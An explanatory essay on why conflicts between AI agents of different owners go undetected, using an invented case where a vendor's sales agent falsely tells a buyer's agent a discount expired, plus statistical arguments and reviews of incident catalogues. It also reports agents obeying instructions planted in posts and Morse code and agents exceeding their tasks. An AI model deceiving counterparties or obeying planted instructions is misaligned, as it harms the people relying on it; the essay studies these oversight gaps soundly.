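# Why conflicts between AI agents of different owners may go undetected and unreported

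## The question and an example

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that plans and acts through tools with some independence. It can search, send messages, fill in forms and make payments, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Most agents work inside one company or for one person, but a growing number deal with agents that act for somebody else, to buy, sell, book or settle a complaint. When the two sides want different things, these dealings can go wrong in much the same way as dealings between people. Yet public collections of AI failures contain very few such cases. This may be because few happen, or because many happen and nobody is in a position to see them.

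### A licence renewal

In an invented example, a company wants to renew a software licence with a list price of $400 a year. Existing customers get $40 off. The company has told its purchasing agent to renew at $420 or less, and the agent asks the vendor's sales agent whether any discount applies. The sales agent has just read in the vendor's price file that the discount runs until the end of the year. It has been told to bring in as much revenue as it can, but nobody at the vendor told it to lie. It replies that the discount expired last month. The purchasing agent accepts this, pays $400 and marks the job as done.

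The buyer has overpaid by $40. If the same thing happens in 50,000 renewals, the vendor's customers lose $2 million in total, but none of them loses enough to justify an hour of an accountant's time.

| Record | What it contains | How it looks to its holder |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's log | The $420 ceiling, the question about a discount, the reply, a payment of $400 | A renewal within budget |
| Seller's log | A look-up in the price file, the question, the reply, a sale at $400 | A good sale |
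| Seller's price file | $40 off for existing customers until 31 December | An ordinary price list |

Both logs contain the false sentence, and nothing in either log marks it as false. The buyer has no access to the price file. The vendor does, and could catch the lie by checking its agent's messages against the file, but it has no reason to check a sale made at list price. To establish that the statement was false and that the buyer paid more because of it, someone would have to compare both logs with the price file, and normally nobody has all three.

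The set-up is plausible. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a study led from the software company Salesforce, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) ran agents for buyers and sellers with private instructions and prices. Their scenarios included software renewals under confidential discount rules. Across more than 2,500 recorded runs of many kinds, they found no agent that went back to a source to check a factual claim from its counterpart. This suggests that a real purchasing agent would probably not catch a sales agent's lie, though laboratory runs can't show how often real sales agents lie.

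### Agents, owners, logs and conflicts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. This loop separates an agent from a chatbot. An agent's *owner* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, which much of the literature calls the "principal". The owner usually did not build the model. An agent's *log* is the stored record of what that one agent received, reasoned, sent and did. A *cross-owner interaction* occurs when agents with different owners exchange messages, or interfere with each other without exchanging any.

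Two agents can run on the same model and have different owners. A model's maker can run any number of copies of it at once, and one copy becomes the buyer's agent and another the seller's through the instructions, documents and credentials each receives. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an example. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees an agent each, built on its model Claude, and let the agents trade the employees' belongings without consulting the employees. In the run that counted, every agent used the same version of Claude, and together they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

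In two parallel runs, some participants were randomly assigned a weaker version of the agent. For the same item, the stronger version earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. Participants did not notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 with the stronger agent and 4.06 with the weaker, on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. This was a pilot among volunteers from one company, and losing to a better bargainer is not misconduct. Still, Anthropic could measure the disadvantage only because it had run the same market several times, which no ordinary owner can do.

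A *conflict* here is an interaction between agents of different owners in which incompatible aims lead to deception, obstruction, exploitation or escalation. Hard but honest bargaining does not count. The renewal would have involved no conflict if the sales agent had simply refused to go below $400, kept its lowest acceptable price to itself, or passed on the wrong date in good faith after reading an out-of-date price file. The buyer cannot tell such an error from a lie from the message alone, because it receives the same sentence either way. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe the same problem in their own runs, where an outside observer would have to go through the logs to tell whether a false claim that a document was missing was deliberate deception.

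The standard map of this territory is Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, who sort failures by what the agents want and what people want from them:

- Miscoordination: agents share a goal and still fail to reach it together. If buyer and vendor both want the renewal settled by 30 June, but one agent reads the date as the day of the order and the other as the day of payment, the licence may lapse although nobody wished it.
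- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete. If the sales agents of three rival vendors settle on high prices, the agents get on perfectly well and the customers pay.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly than the definition above. For them it covers any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap, that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have left at least one party better off and none worse off. This includes overfishing and wasteful negotiations in which everyone told the truth. In the contract negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues staged, 73 of 175 valid agreements fell short in this way, and many of those need not have involved any deceit. But a strict reading of the Pareto test leaves out the licence renewal. The $40 moved from one firm to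 the other without waste, so no alternative would have helped the buyer without costing the vendor. A definition based on deception and exploitation includes the renewal and excludes honest but inefficient negotiations, so it better suits the question of what victims fail to see.

### Where agents of different owners meet

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction.

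In the first tier, *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect and stop all of them. Examples are an insurer's internal claims pipeline and a coding assistant that starts helper agents. In the second, *federated governance*, several organisations send agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, either negotiated by the participants or set by a marketplace. In the third, *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no governing authority. The licence renewal falls in the second tier if the buyer's agent has signed in under the vendor's terms of use, and in the third if it arrives unannounced and nobody can vouch for it.

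Conflicts in the narrow sense need at least two owners, so they belong to the second and third tiers. Reid and colleagues observe that in these tiers each organisation's logs and monitoring stay within that organisation unless somebody has built shared infrastructure. Without it, the interaction has no *shared record*, meaning a record that covers all sides and that someone other than a single participant can read.

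Evidence on how much traffic the two upper tiers carry is patchy, but most of it suggests there was little until recently. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues described systems of several advanced agents as rare, and the existing ones as often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 69 deployed agents and found that 92.5% served human users, either employees or outside customers. The rest served other software, which may not have been an agent or belonged to another owner, so at most about 8% were built to deal with another owner's agent. However, the survey sorted agents by their intended users, so its figures would not show cases where a customer sends an agent to a help desk designed for people.

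By mid-2026, companies' use of agents had changed less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and reported two dominant patterns: internal productivity agents whose work a person or a program can check, and customer-facing agents that are tightly restricted. Companies rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, even within a firm. The commercial negotiating agents the researchers could identify worked on only one side of a deal. Pactum's agents bargain for Walmart with human suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with carriers who are, for now, largely people. Automation on both sides is further along in pricing, where retailers already use software that changes prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. These findings are impressions from a limited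 round of interviews, which Reid and colleagues call a snapshot, and can't be used to estimate how common each practice is.

The third tier is even harder to gauge. Some agents do operate in it. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for other agents to obey. But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the government's summary of the same work, describes the identity registers and reputation systems that would let strangers' agents trade with some confidence as "not widely established". In November 2026, Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) still presented a personal agent bargaining with a hotel's agent as a demonstration, set in a fictional town.

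Consumer agents are developing quickly. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026, and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, quotes the company's promise that it can "negotiate on their behalf". The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* gives an outside estimate of about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, and describes OpenAI's rival product, Dots, which launched on 29 September. According to International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*, a Meta executive said that Muse had negotiated a cable bill down by $85 a month, and the company now offers a version that deals with customers for small firms. OpenAI also sells companies Presence, a product for running agents that resolve customers' issues. A shopper and a shop can therefore now use agents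 from the same company while having opposite interests in the price.

None of this evidence counts dealings between agents of different owners. Download figures don't measure negotiations, and Meta's cable anecdote leaves open whether the other party was a person or a program. The makers of these agents also appear to be still working out the basics. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report from October 2026, describes Anthropic asking law firms how insistent a bargaining agent should be and how far it should trust other agents.

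Interactions with an agent on both sides were probably scarce up to the summer of 2026 and have probably become more common since, though nobody has measured by how much. The increase is difficult to measure because a company may take part in cross-owner interactions without knowing it. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may classify its customer-service system in the first tier, believing that it talks only to people, when some customers have sent an agent.

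### Two explanations, and five steps to a public record

The *single-owner explanation* is that reports of conflict are scarce because few agents of different owners interact yet. The deployment evidence gives this real support, at least for the period before September 2026. The *visibility explanation* is that reports are scarce because few of the conflicts that do occur can be seen, recognised and recorded. The invented renewal example shows how this could happen without anyone hiding anything.

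Both explanations are probably at least partly true. Few dealings produce few conflicts, and most of those may still go unseen. How much each one accounts for the lack of reports affects what we should expect next. If reports are rare almost entirely because dealings are rare, reports should increase as personal agents spread, and the present ways of collecting them may be enough. If poor visibility is also a large cause, losses can grow for years while the public record stays nearly empty.

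A conflict must pass through five steps before it appears in that record, and the licence renewal case could drop out at any of the last four.

1. *It occurs.* The sales agent makes a false statement and the buyer pays $40 too much.
2. *Someone notices.* A person, or a monitoring program, has to see that something is off. With a renewal inside budget on one side and a good sale on the other, probably nobody does.
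3. *Someone recognises it as an interaction failure.* Suppose an accountant at the buyer's firm does spot the missing discount. The natural conclusion is that the firm's own agent forgot to claim it, and the fix is a better instruction to that agent.
4. *Someone reports it.* Writing up the case costs the buyer more than the $40 it lost. The vendor would be reporting itself.
5. *Someone files it where others can find it.* That usually means an *incident catalogue*, a public collection of reported AI failures such as the AI Incident Database. An entry headed "chatbot quotes wrong price", with no mention of a second agent, would be in the catalogue and still be lost to anyone searching for conflicts between agents.

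The *capture rate* is the share of conflicts that end up as identifiable entries in a public record. It depends on every step after the first, so it will be low if most conflicts are lost at even one of those steps.

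## What an absence of reports can show

To get from conflicts to catalogue entries, multiply the number of conflicts by the chance of passing each of the four later steps:

*expected records = conflicts × P(noticed) × P(recognised) × P(reported) × P(filed)*

Each probability covers only the conflicts that passed the step before, so P(reported) is the chance that somebody reports a conflict once somebody has recognised it as one. The product of the four is the capture rate. Here are two invented cases, with the probability of passing each step in brackets:

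| | Many conflicts, poor visibility | Few conflicts, better visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 10,000 | 100 |
| Noticed | 1,000 (0.1) | 50 (0.5) |
| Recognised | 200 (0.2) | 30 (0.6) |
| Reported | 10 (0.05) | 6 (0.2) |
| Filed | 3 (0.3) | 3 (0.5) |
| Capture rate | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

The catalogue has three entries in both cases, although conflicts are a hundred times as common in the first. No single step in the first case looks implausible. Even the worst lets through one conflict in twenty, but together the four steps leave only 3 in 10,000.

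The same ambiguity affects any count that depends on people coming forward. In *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, Bradshaw and Blei (2024) studied the counts of reported sexual assaults that US colleges must publish each year. In their model, the true number of assaults at a college follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent events) with mean λ, and each assault has a probability *p* of being reported. The published count then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ × *p*, so every pair of λ and *p* with the same product fits the data equally well. They cite an earlier result that, under some standard ways of expressing ignorance about both quantities, the expected number of true events is infinite.

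Bradshaw and Blei resolved this ambiguity with a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them. A survey of agents' owners would help less, because some owners, like the buyer in the licence renewal, don't know that anything happened. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) points out that a statistical model of the reports can't show by itself whether a given factor affects the events or the reporting. A large firm might file more reports because its agents get into more conflicts or because it employs more auditors.

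### When an empty catalogue is informative

Bayes' rule shows how much an empty catalogue of conflicts should change the odds between two hypotheses. The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an empty catalogue under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If conflicts enter the catalogue independently and rarely, the number of entries is roughly Poisson, and the chance of finding none is about e^(−m), where m is the expected number.

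| Capture rate | Chance of no records, 100 conflicts | Chance of no records, 10,000 conflicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.970 | 0.050 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.00003 | 0.997 | 0.741 | 1.35 to 1 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.984 | 0.395 | 2.5 to 1 |

An observer who starts at even odds and knows that the capture rate is 0.0003 should be about 95% sure of the smaller number after seeing an empty catalogue. If the capture rate were a tenth of that, the same empty catalogue would leave the observer only 57% sure.

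In practice nobody knows the capture rate. The last row is for someone who thinks the two rates equally likely, and even this modest doubt makes an empty catalogue much weaker evidence about the number of conflicts. It is partly evidence about the capture rate instead. Someone with independent grounds for believing in 10,000 conflicts would go from 50% to 94% confident that the capture rate is the lower of the two. An empty catalogue is therefore good evidence about conflicts only if somebody has established the capture rate by other means. If the rate is known, we can be roughly 95% confident that the number of conflicts is no more than 3 divided by the rate, which is 100 conflicts at a rate of 0.03 and 100,000 at 0.00003.

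The independence assumption also makes the evidence look stronger than it may be. Suppose that all 10,000 conflicts come from one vendor's sales agent, that a journalist has a one-in-ten chance of exposing it, and that exposure would produce 30 records. The expected number of records is still 3, but the catalogue stays empty with probability 0.9, and the ratio falls from 19 to about 1.1. Some catalogues would record fewer than 30 entries for such a case. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a study of publicly disclosed agent failures, gives a coordinated campaign one record however many victims it has, so 50,000 overcharged renewals might make a single entry.

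Philosophers have reached much the same conclusion about the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* describes what it calls the Probabilistic View, under which the maxim fails when we would strongly expect to find evidence. The geologist Dugald Bell, credited with the earliest known version of the maxim, did not follow it in 1897. He rejected a theory that the sea had once covered the land because a sea would have left traces in innumerable places and geologists had found very few. A lie to a purchasing agent leaves only a handful of traces, so failing to find any is much weaker evidence that no lie was told.

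### Capture rates in fields that have measured them

The closest thing to a step-by-step measurement comes from hospitals. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), followed individual events from the bedside to the regulator. (CMS runs Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65.) Reviewers read the medical records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. The inspector general's office then asked the hospitals about each event and got answers on 266.

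The hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events in their own incident systems. HHS OIG found that federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those 94. They reported 5 of the 15 and voluntarily reported another 7 that no rule covered. So 12 of the 266 events, or 4.5%, were reported to an outside body, excluding confidential reports to patient safety organisations.

Most of the unreported harm events in hospitals were lost before anyone had to decide whether to tell a regulator. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, staff did not consider 46% of the events that hospitals missed to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* often traces the omissions to narrow definitions of harm.

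Doctors report side effects of drugs at similarly low rates. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that found under-reporting as high as 94%. Severe reactions can also go unreported. Of 674 Canadian episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme.

These rates are low, but they are much closer to the 0.03 of the second invented case than to the 0.0003 of the first. If conflicts between agents had a capture rate of 4.5%, a hundred of them would produce four or five records, and a nearly empty catalogue would be good evidence that conflicts are rare. The visibility explanation therefore holds only if conflicts between agents are much harder to see than harm in hospitals. This is plausible, because a hospital has trained staff at the bedside, some legal duty to report, and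 a medical record that an inspector can read from admission to discharge, while the buyer in the renewal has only one side of a conversation and a payment within budget. But these differences don't show how much lower the capture rate would be, and nobody has measured it.

Other AI failures can't be used to estimate the missing figure. Reid and colleagues observe that people mostly report the most dramatic agent failures, such as an agent deleting its owner's emails while she watched, or a coding agent deleting a live database. In such cases, the owner can tell that something has gone wrong without seeing anyone else's log.

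### The number of interactions

Even an exact count of conflicts would not show how dangerous these interactions are, because the count depends on both the number of interactions and the share that turn into conflicts. A hundred conflicts is a rate of one in 100 if there were 10,000 interactions, but one in 100,000 if there were 10 million. The single-owner explanation is a claim about the number of interactions, so nobody can test it without an estimate of that number.

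Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together: how readily people observe and report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. They propose starting with a question of the form "among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many events per period?", with every term defined. In the licence example, the question might be, "Among software renewals in which one firm's agent asks another firm's agent about a discount, in how many per year does the answer contradict the vendor's price file?" Answering it requires a count of such renewals, and a vendor may not know which of its customers sent an agent.

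When good data are lacking, Mengesha and colleagues treat the public count as the lowest possible value. They recommend giving no estimate if the plausible values span more than two orders of magnitude. The two invented cases are exactly two orders of magnitude apart, so real uncertainty that wide would be at the limit of what they consider worth estimating.

Learning anything from rare events can take a lot of exposure, as self-driving cars show. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that crash counts can't be used to judge risk without the number of miles driven, and that showing a difference in severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles. Conflicts between agents may be far more common than severe crashes, but poor capture also increases the exposure needed. Suppose 1% of interactions turn into conflicts and the capture rate is 0.03, which is fairly generous.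 A thousand interactions would then produce 0.3 expected records, and the catalogue would have about a three in four chance of staying empty.

### Comparing catalogues

Capture-recapture, a statistical method that ecologists first used to count animals, uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. Suppose one catalogue lists 30 conflicts, another lists 20, and 10 appear in both. The second catalogue contains a third of the conflicts in the first. If it also contains a third of all conflicts, the total would be 60. The two catalogues together list 40 different conflicts, so 20 would be missing from both.

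*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) lists the assumptions behind the standard version: the population stays the same during the count, analysts can match cases across lists, and every case has the same chance of getting onto a given list. Researchers can now relax some of these. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) sorts the sources behind 1,562 recorded deadly incidents into four groups: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Its model lets the chance of a report vary with the number of deaths and lets one group's reporting depend on another's. The model estimates that between 2,170 and 2,952 incidents occurred, so the records cover between 53% and 72% of them. Incidents with few deaths were the most likely to go unrecorded.

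Zens and Sigman warn that any remaining dependence between sources, such as newspapers repeating official statements, would make coverage look better than it is and the estimate of the hidden total too low. Catalogues of AI failures can have the same problem. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which Mengesha and colleagues used, both work from news reports, so one widely read article can put the same case into both.

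A more basic problem arises when some cases cannot appear on any list. In the first invented case, people report only 10 of 10,000 conflicts. Two catalogues that each contain three of those ten, with one in common, give an estimate of 3 × 3 ÷ 1 = 9. That is close to the number of reported conflicts but about a thousand times too low for the total. The overlap gives no information about the 9,990 conflicts that never reached either catalogue's sources.

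More sophisticated models don't solve this problem. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that every such estimate depends on an untestable assumption about how the cases on the lists relate to the cases missing from all of them. Models with different assumptions can fit the same data equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. They conclude that analysts should not produce an estimate from those data if no assumption is defensible. It is hard to see what assumption would be defensible for conflicts that neither owner noticed. A capture rate has to come from outside the catalogues, for instance from planted test cases of the kind that *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures* (2024) analyses.

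### Can the visibility explanation be refuted?

A sceptic may object that an appeal to unseen failures cannot be disproved, because reports would be taken to show that conflicts are happening and a lack of reports would be taken to show that something is hiding them.

The objection is correct about anyone who argues from the catalogue alone. An empty catalogue is no reason to believe in hidden conflicts, because in every row of the Bayesian table it made the smaller number of conflicts more likely, if only slightly. Poor visibility can at most weaken the case that conflicts are rare, and evidence that many are hidden has to come from elsewhere.

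Evidence for the visibility explanation can come from sources other than reports, because it specifies where conflicts go undetected or unreported, and investigators can look there. HHS OIG took this approach when it read patients' records. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and made frauds already under way more likely to come to light. The paper estimates that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The undetected share could be more than two-thirds, since even extra scrutiny presumably misses some frauds.

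Brewer argues that researchers may provisionally treat missing evidence as a real absence, even where they had little hope of finding any, because this gives them a framework for investigating the assumptions involved. A sceptical researcher could provisionally adopt the single-owner explanation in this way and then check its assumptions, above all that owners would usually notice a conflict if they had one.

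The two explanations lead to different expectations in several situations:

- *A shared record arrives and traffic stays the same.* If conflicts are scarce only because interactions are, reports per thousand interactions should hardly change. If poor visibility is a large cause, they should jump.
- *Auditors pool the logs of both sides.* The visibility explanation predicts conflicts that neither owner had noticed. On the single-owner explanation, auditors should find few conflicts that the owners don't already know about. If a large audit with access to the relevant price files and instructions finds none, the visibility explanation is in serious trouble, and a defender who replies that the conflicts are too subtle even for pooled logs is no longer making a claim that anyone can check.
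- *The conflicts on record differ from the conflicts in the logs.* Poor visibility should leave a public record full of large, sudden losses, with the $40 ones missing. If visibility is good, the two should look much alike.

Reports that rise with traffic don't favour either explanation, because if conflicts increase tenfold and the capture rate stays the same, expected records go from 3 to 30 in both invented cases. A catalogue that stays almost empty as traffic grows is more informative. At a capture rate of 0.03, growth from 100 conflicts to 10,000 should take a catalogue from 3 entries to 300. If traffic grew a hundredfold and those entries didn't appear, either the capture rate would be far below 0.03 or agents would be coming into conflict less often per interaction than before, and only an audit could show which.

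A jump in reports after a shared record is introduced would be more persuasive, and hospitals provide a rough precedent. Between HHS OIG's earlier and later studies, the share of harm events that hospitals missed fell from 86% to 49%, while the share of Medicare patients harmed fell only from 27% to 25%. Anyone counting reports in the hospitals' own systems would have seen a steep rise and might have concluded that care was getting more dangerous.

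The number of reports can also jump for reasons unrelated to either explanation. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that growth in the EU's database of drug reactions seems to come mainly from non-serious reports by members of the public, after legal changes took effect in 2012. News coverage can also increase reports, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search trends to separate surges of attention from changes in risk. A fair test would compare marketplaces that adopt a shared record with similar ones that don't, over the same months, so that publicity and new rules affect both groups.

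## Counts from public incident catalogues

None of the main public catalogues of AI failures labels its entries by who owned the agents, so the number of recorded incidents involving agents of different owners can't be looked up directly. Two recent studies come closest to a count. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) places 8 of 199 agent incidents in a multi-agent setting but doesn't note whose agents they were. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 695 incidents and finds none in which agents acted for parties with conflicting interests. The meaning of these small figures depends on how cases get into the catalogues and how people then sort them.

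### How cases reach the catalogues

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit material. It accepts reports of any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors pass on news articles they happen to read, though the database also takes academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Human editors group the submissions into incidents, of which there were 1,460 at the time. MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* gives a later figure of 1,600.

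The OECD's monitor takes clusters of related articles from a news service instead of relying on contributors, and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it, about ten times the AI Incident Database's total. Part of the difference is repetition, because articles about one event can become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart. A search for US cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm returned 77 entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained.

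MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database, so it misses any incident the database misses. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), a language model reads the database's reports and labels each incident under five classification schemes. One scheme has 24 subdomains of risk, including "multi-agent risks".

The Agent Incident Registry is narrower but more detailed. Its curators searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. Each record must include a retrievable source and a sentence from it that establishes the event. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which has 44 incidents by Wang, Alam and colleagues' count. METR scores each incident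 for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope and what it did to conceal its actions.

The catalogues' contents reflect these channels. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of the incidents reported to the AI Incident Database. The registry draws more on security research. Of its 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 75 come from a single research site, and none of those 75 involved actual harm to anyone. The ten most common sources supply just over half of the 336.

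Of the incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected, 72 caused harm in ordinary use. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 of them, which an owner can notice without anyone else's help. But that count may partly reflect the wide use of coding agents, which can delete data, so it doesn't by itself show that other harms are going unseen.

### The nearest available counts

The figure of 8 in 199 comes from ROGUE-AI, a project that rebuilds reported incidents offline to test what caused them. AI agents searched the web in six rounds and found 253 incidents that first came to light between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents checked each one against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account, and verified 244. The project kept the 199 incidents that could be rebuilt without training a model and in which an action chosen by an agent caused the harm.

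Two language models then classified each incident by setting and root cause. In three of the eight multi-agent incidents, an agent followed instructions in untrusted text. In three more, an agent went beyond its task in pursuit of a goal. In the other two, one agent took a serious step without a check that a human process would have required, and one broke an explicit rule.

None of these labels records who owned the agents, so anywhere from zero to eight of the incidents could have involved different owners. The project's simulation for this setting consists of several agents with relays and shared memory, which sounds more like one organisation's system than two firms doing business. Its named example is a transfer of cryptocurrency that Grok, xAI's chatbot, relayed after somebody posted a message in Morse code. An outsider used Grok to reach another agent that could move the money. Neither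 agent was pursuing an aim against the other, so this was an attack by a person and not a conflict in the narrow sense, whoever owned the agents. An incident with many agents can also involve only one owner. In the most widely covered incident in the collection, about 1,200 agents shared a message board before some of them attacked the company Hugging Face, and all of them were running in OpenAI's own tests.

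The count of eight could also be too low. Each incident gets only one setting, and a sales agent that misstates a discount would fit "customer-facing" at least as well as "multi-agent". The root cause would probably be "fabrication", which covers false statements that somebody relies on. Two incidents are already labelled "customer-facing" and "fabrication", and one more in another setting has the root cause "manipulation", defined as persuasion by a person or an agent. The project also excludes cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, so it would have left out the renewal if the vendor had ordered its agent to lie about the discount.

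Current models can still make such mistakes, despite the low number. Wang, Alam and colleagues ran five current models through nine multi-agent replications. In seven of them, the models caused the reported harm significantly more often than in a matched version without the suspected cause. Only 32 of all 108 replications showed such a difference.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues reached their count of zero by a different method. They took 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, another hand-curated collection, as both stood on 17 June 2026. They searched these by product name, tag and title, which gave 950 candidates. They kept only those that involved a real agent and actual harm, and in which the failure arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it. Under this last rule, a failure that happens entirely among agents counts only if it affects people.

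The rule makes the count of zero less informative, but probably not worthless. It removed only 68 candidates, and the researchers' examples are disputes over training data and companies' data practices, so it can't have excluded many conflicts between agents. The licence renewal might have qualified for inclusion, since the consequences reached a buyer who was using one of the agents.

A bigger weakness is that most of the 695 incidents could hardly have involved a second agent. The study's definition of an agent includes chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot, and only 242 incidents were "high autonomy", meaning the agent took the lead. If those 242 were a random sample of reports about autonomous agents, finding no cases with opposed owners would not rule out a true share of about 1 in 80. The study also found that 23 of 280 records its searches had passed over belonged in it,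 which suggests that it missed about 230 in all.

The labels in the other two catalogues don't measure cross-owner conflict any better. "Multi-agent system" is one of the registry's 12 categories for the part of a system involved in an event, but *The Agent Incident Registry* doesn't break down the 487 records by category, and the category doesn't record who owns the agents. The registry also applies a list of ten security risks from the non-profit OWASP, including insecure communication between agents. The code for that risk applies only if somebody injected, faked, replayed, intercepted or altered a message on its way. It would not cover the sales agent's false statement, which reached the buyer exactly as the agent had sent it.

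The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* allows only one subdomain per incident. A lie from one agent to another might count as fraud, a lack of capability or a multi-agent risk, and the case is missing from the counts for the two labels the model doesn't assign. An earlier version of the tracker put the overwhelming majority of incidents about AI system safety and failures under lack of capability or robustness. The project has compared the model's labels with those of human experts on only ten incidents, two of which were in the AI system safety and failures category. At most two incidents can therefore have tested whether the model recognises a multi-agent failure, so any count under that label could be too high or too low.

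### The licence renewal as a database entry

Suppose that a journalist obtained both logs and the vendor's price file, worked out that the sales agent had lied about the $40 discount, and published the story. A reader could then submit the article to the AI Incident Database. Pages such as the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* sort incidents by the part that an organisation or system played, and the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* adds several sets of labels. The renewal would look roughly like this:

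| Field | What an editor could enter | What the field leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Description and linked reports | The whole story, as the article tells it | Nothing that the journalist knew |
| Developer | The makers of the agents | That there were two agents, if one company made both |
| Deployer | The vendor and the buyer | Which firm ran which agent |
| Affected party | The buyer | That the buyer's own agent accepted the false claim |
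| Implicated systems | Both agents | Which agent lied and which relied on the lie |
| Related entities | A link between the vendor and the buyer | Whether they were partners or on opposite sides |
| MIT subdomain | One label, such as fraud | The other labels that would also fit |

The free text could include every detail, even the $420 ceiling and the date in the price file, but the structured fields would record the names without the relationship between them. A search for incidents with two deployers would therefore return the renewal alongside cases in which two firms had jointly run one faulty system. Wang, Xiao and colleagues list other facts that have no field of their own in either the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC repository, such as how autonomous the agent was, whether anyone had to approve its actions and whether the outcome could be undone.

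The registry's scheme has more detail about agents, but each record belongs to only one class, so recording the renewal would mean choosing between two accurate descriptions. From the vendor's side, it is a safety failure, a class reserved for events that no adversary triggered, because the vendor's agent lied without orders. From the buyer's side, it looks more like an attack in ordinary use, because someone else's agent made the false statement that led to the payment. The registry also has a field for the size of financial losses, but its analysis omits the field because so few sources give a figure.

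### Forms and sources

These gaps lend some support to the complaint that incident catalogues assume a single faulty system. On the public site of its *Agent Incident Registry*, Enkrypt AI asks anyone who submits a source to add a sentence on what "the agent" did, in the singular. METR's deception score is about concealment, but the sales agent concealed nothing from the vendor, whose log contains the false sentence in full.

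Editors at the AI Incident Database can name several organisations in one incident. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) names three companies in its title. The OECD's monitor can also describe interactions between agents, as in *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026). That entry summarises research and new products but describes no particular case of harm, so a count of the monitor's search results for interacting agents would include some articles about the risk as if they were incidents.

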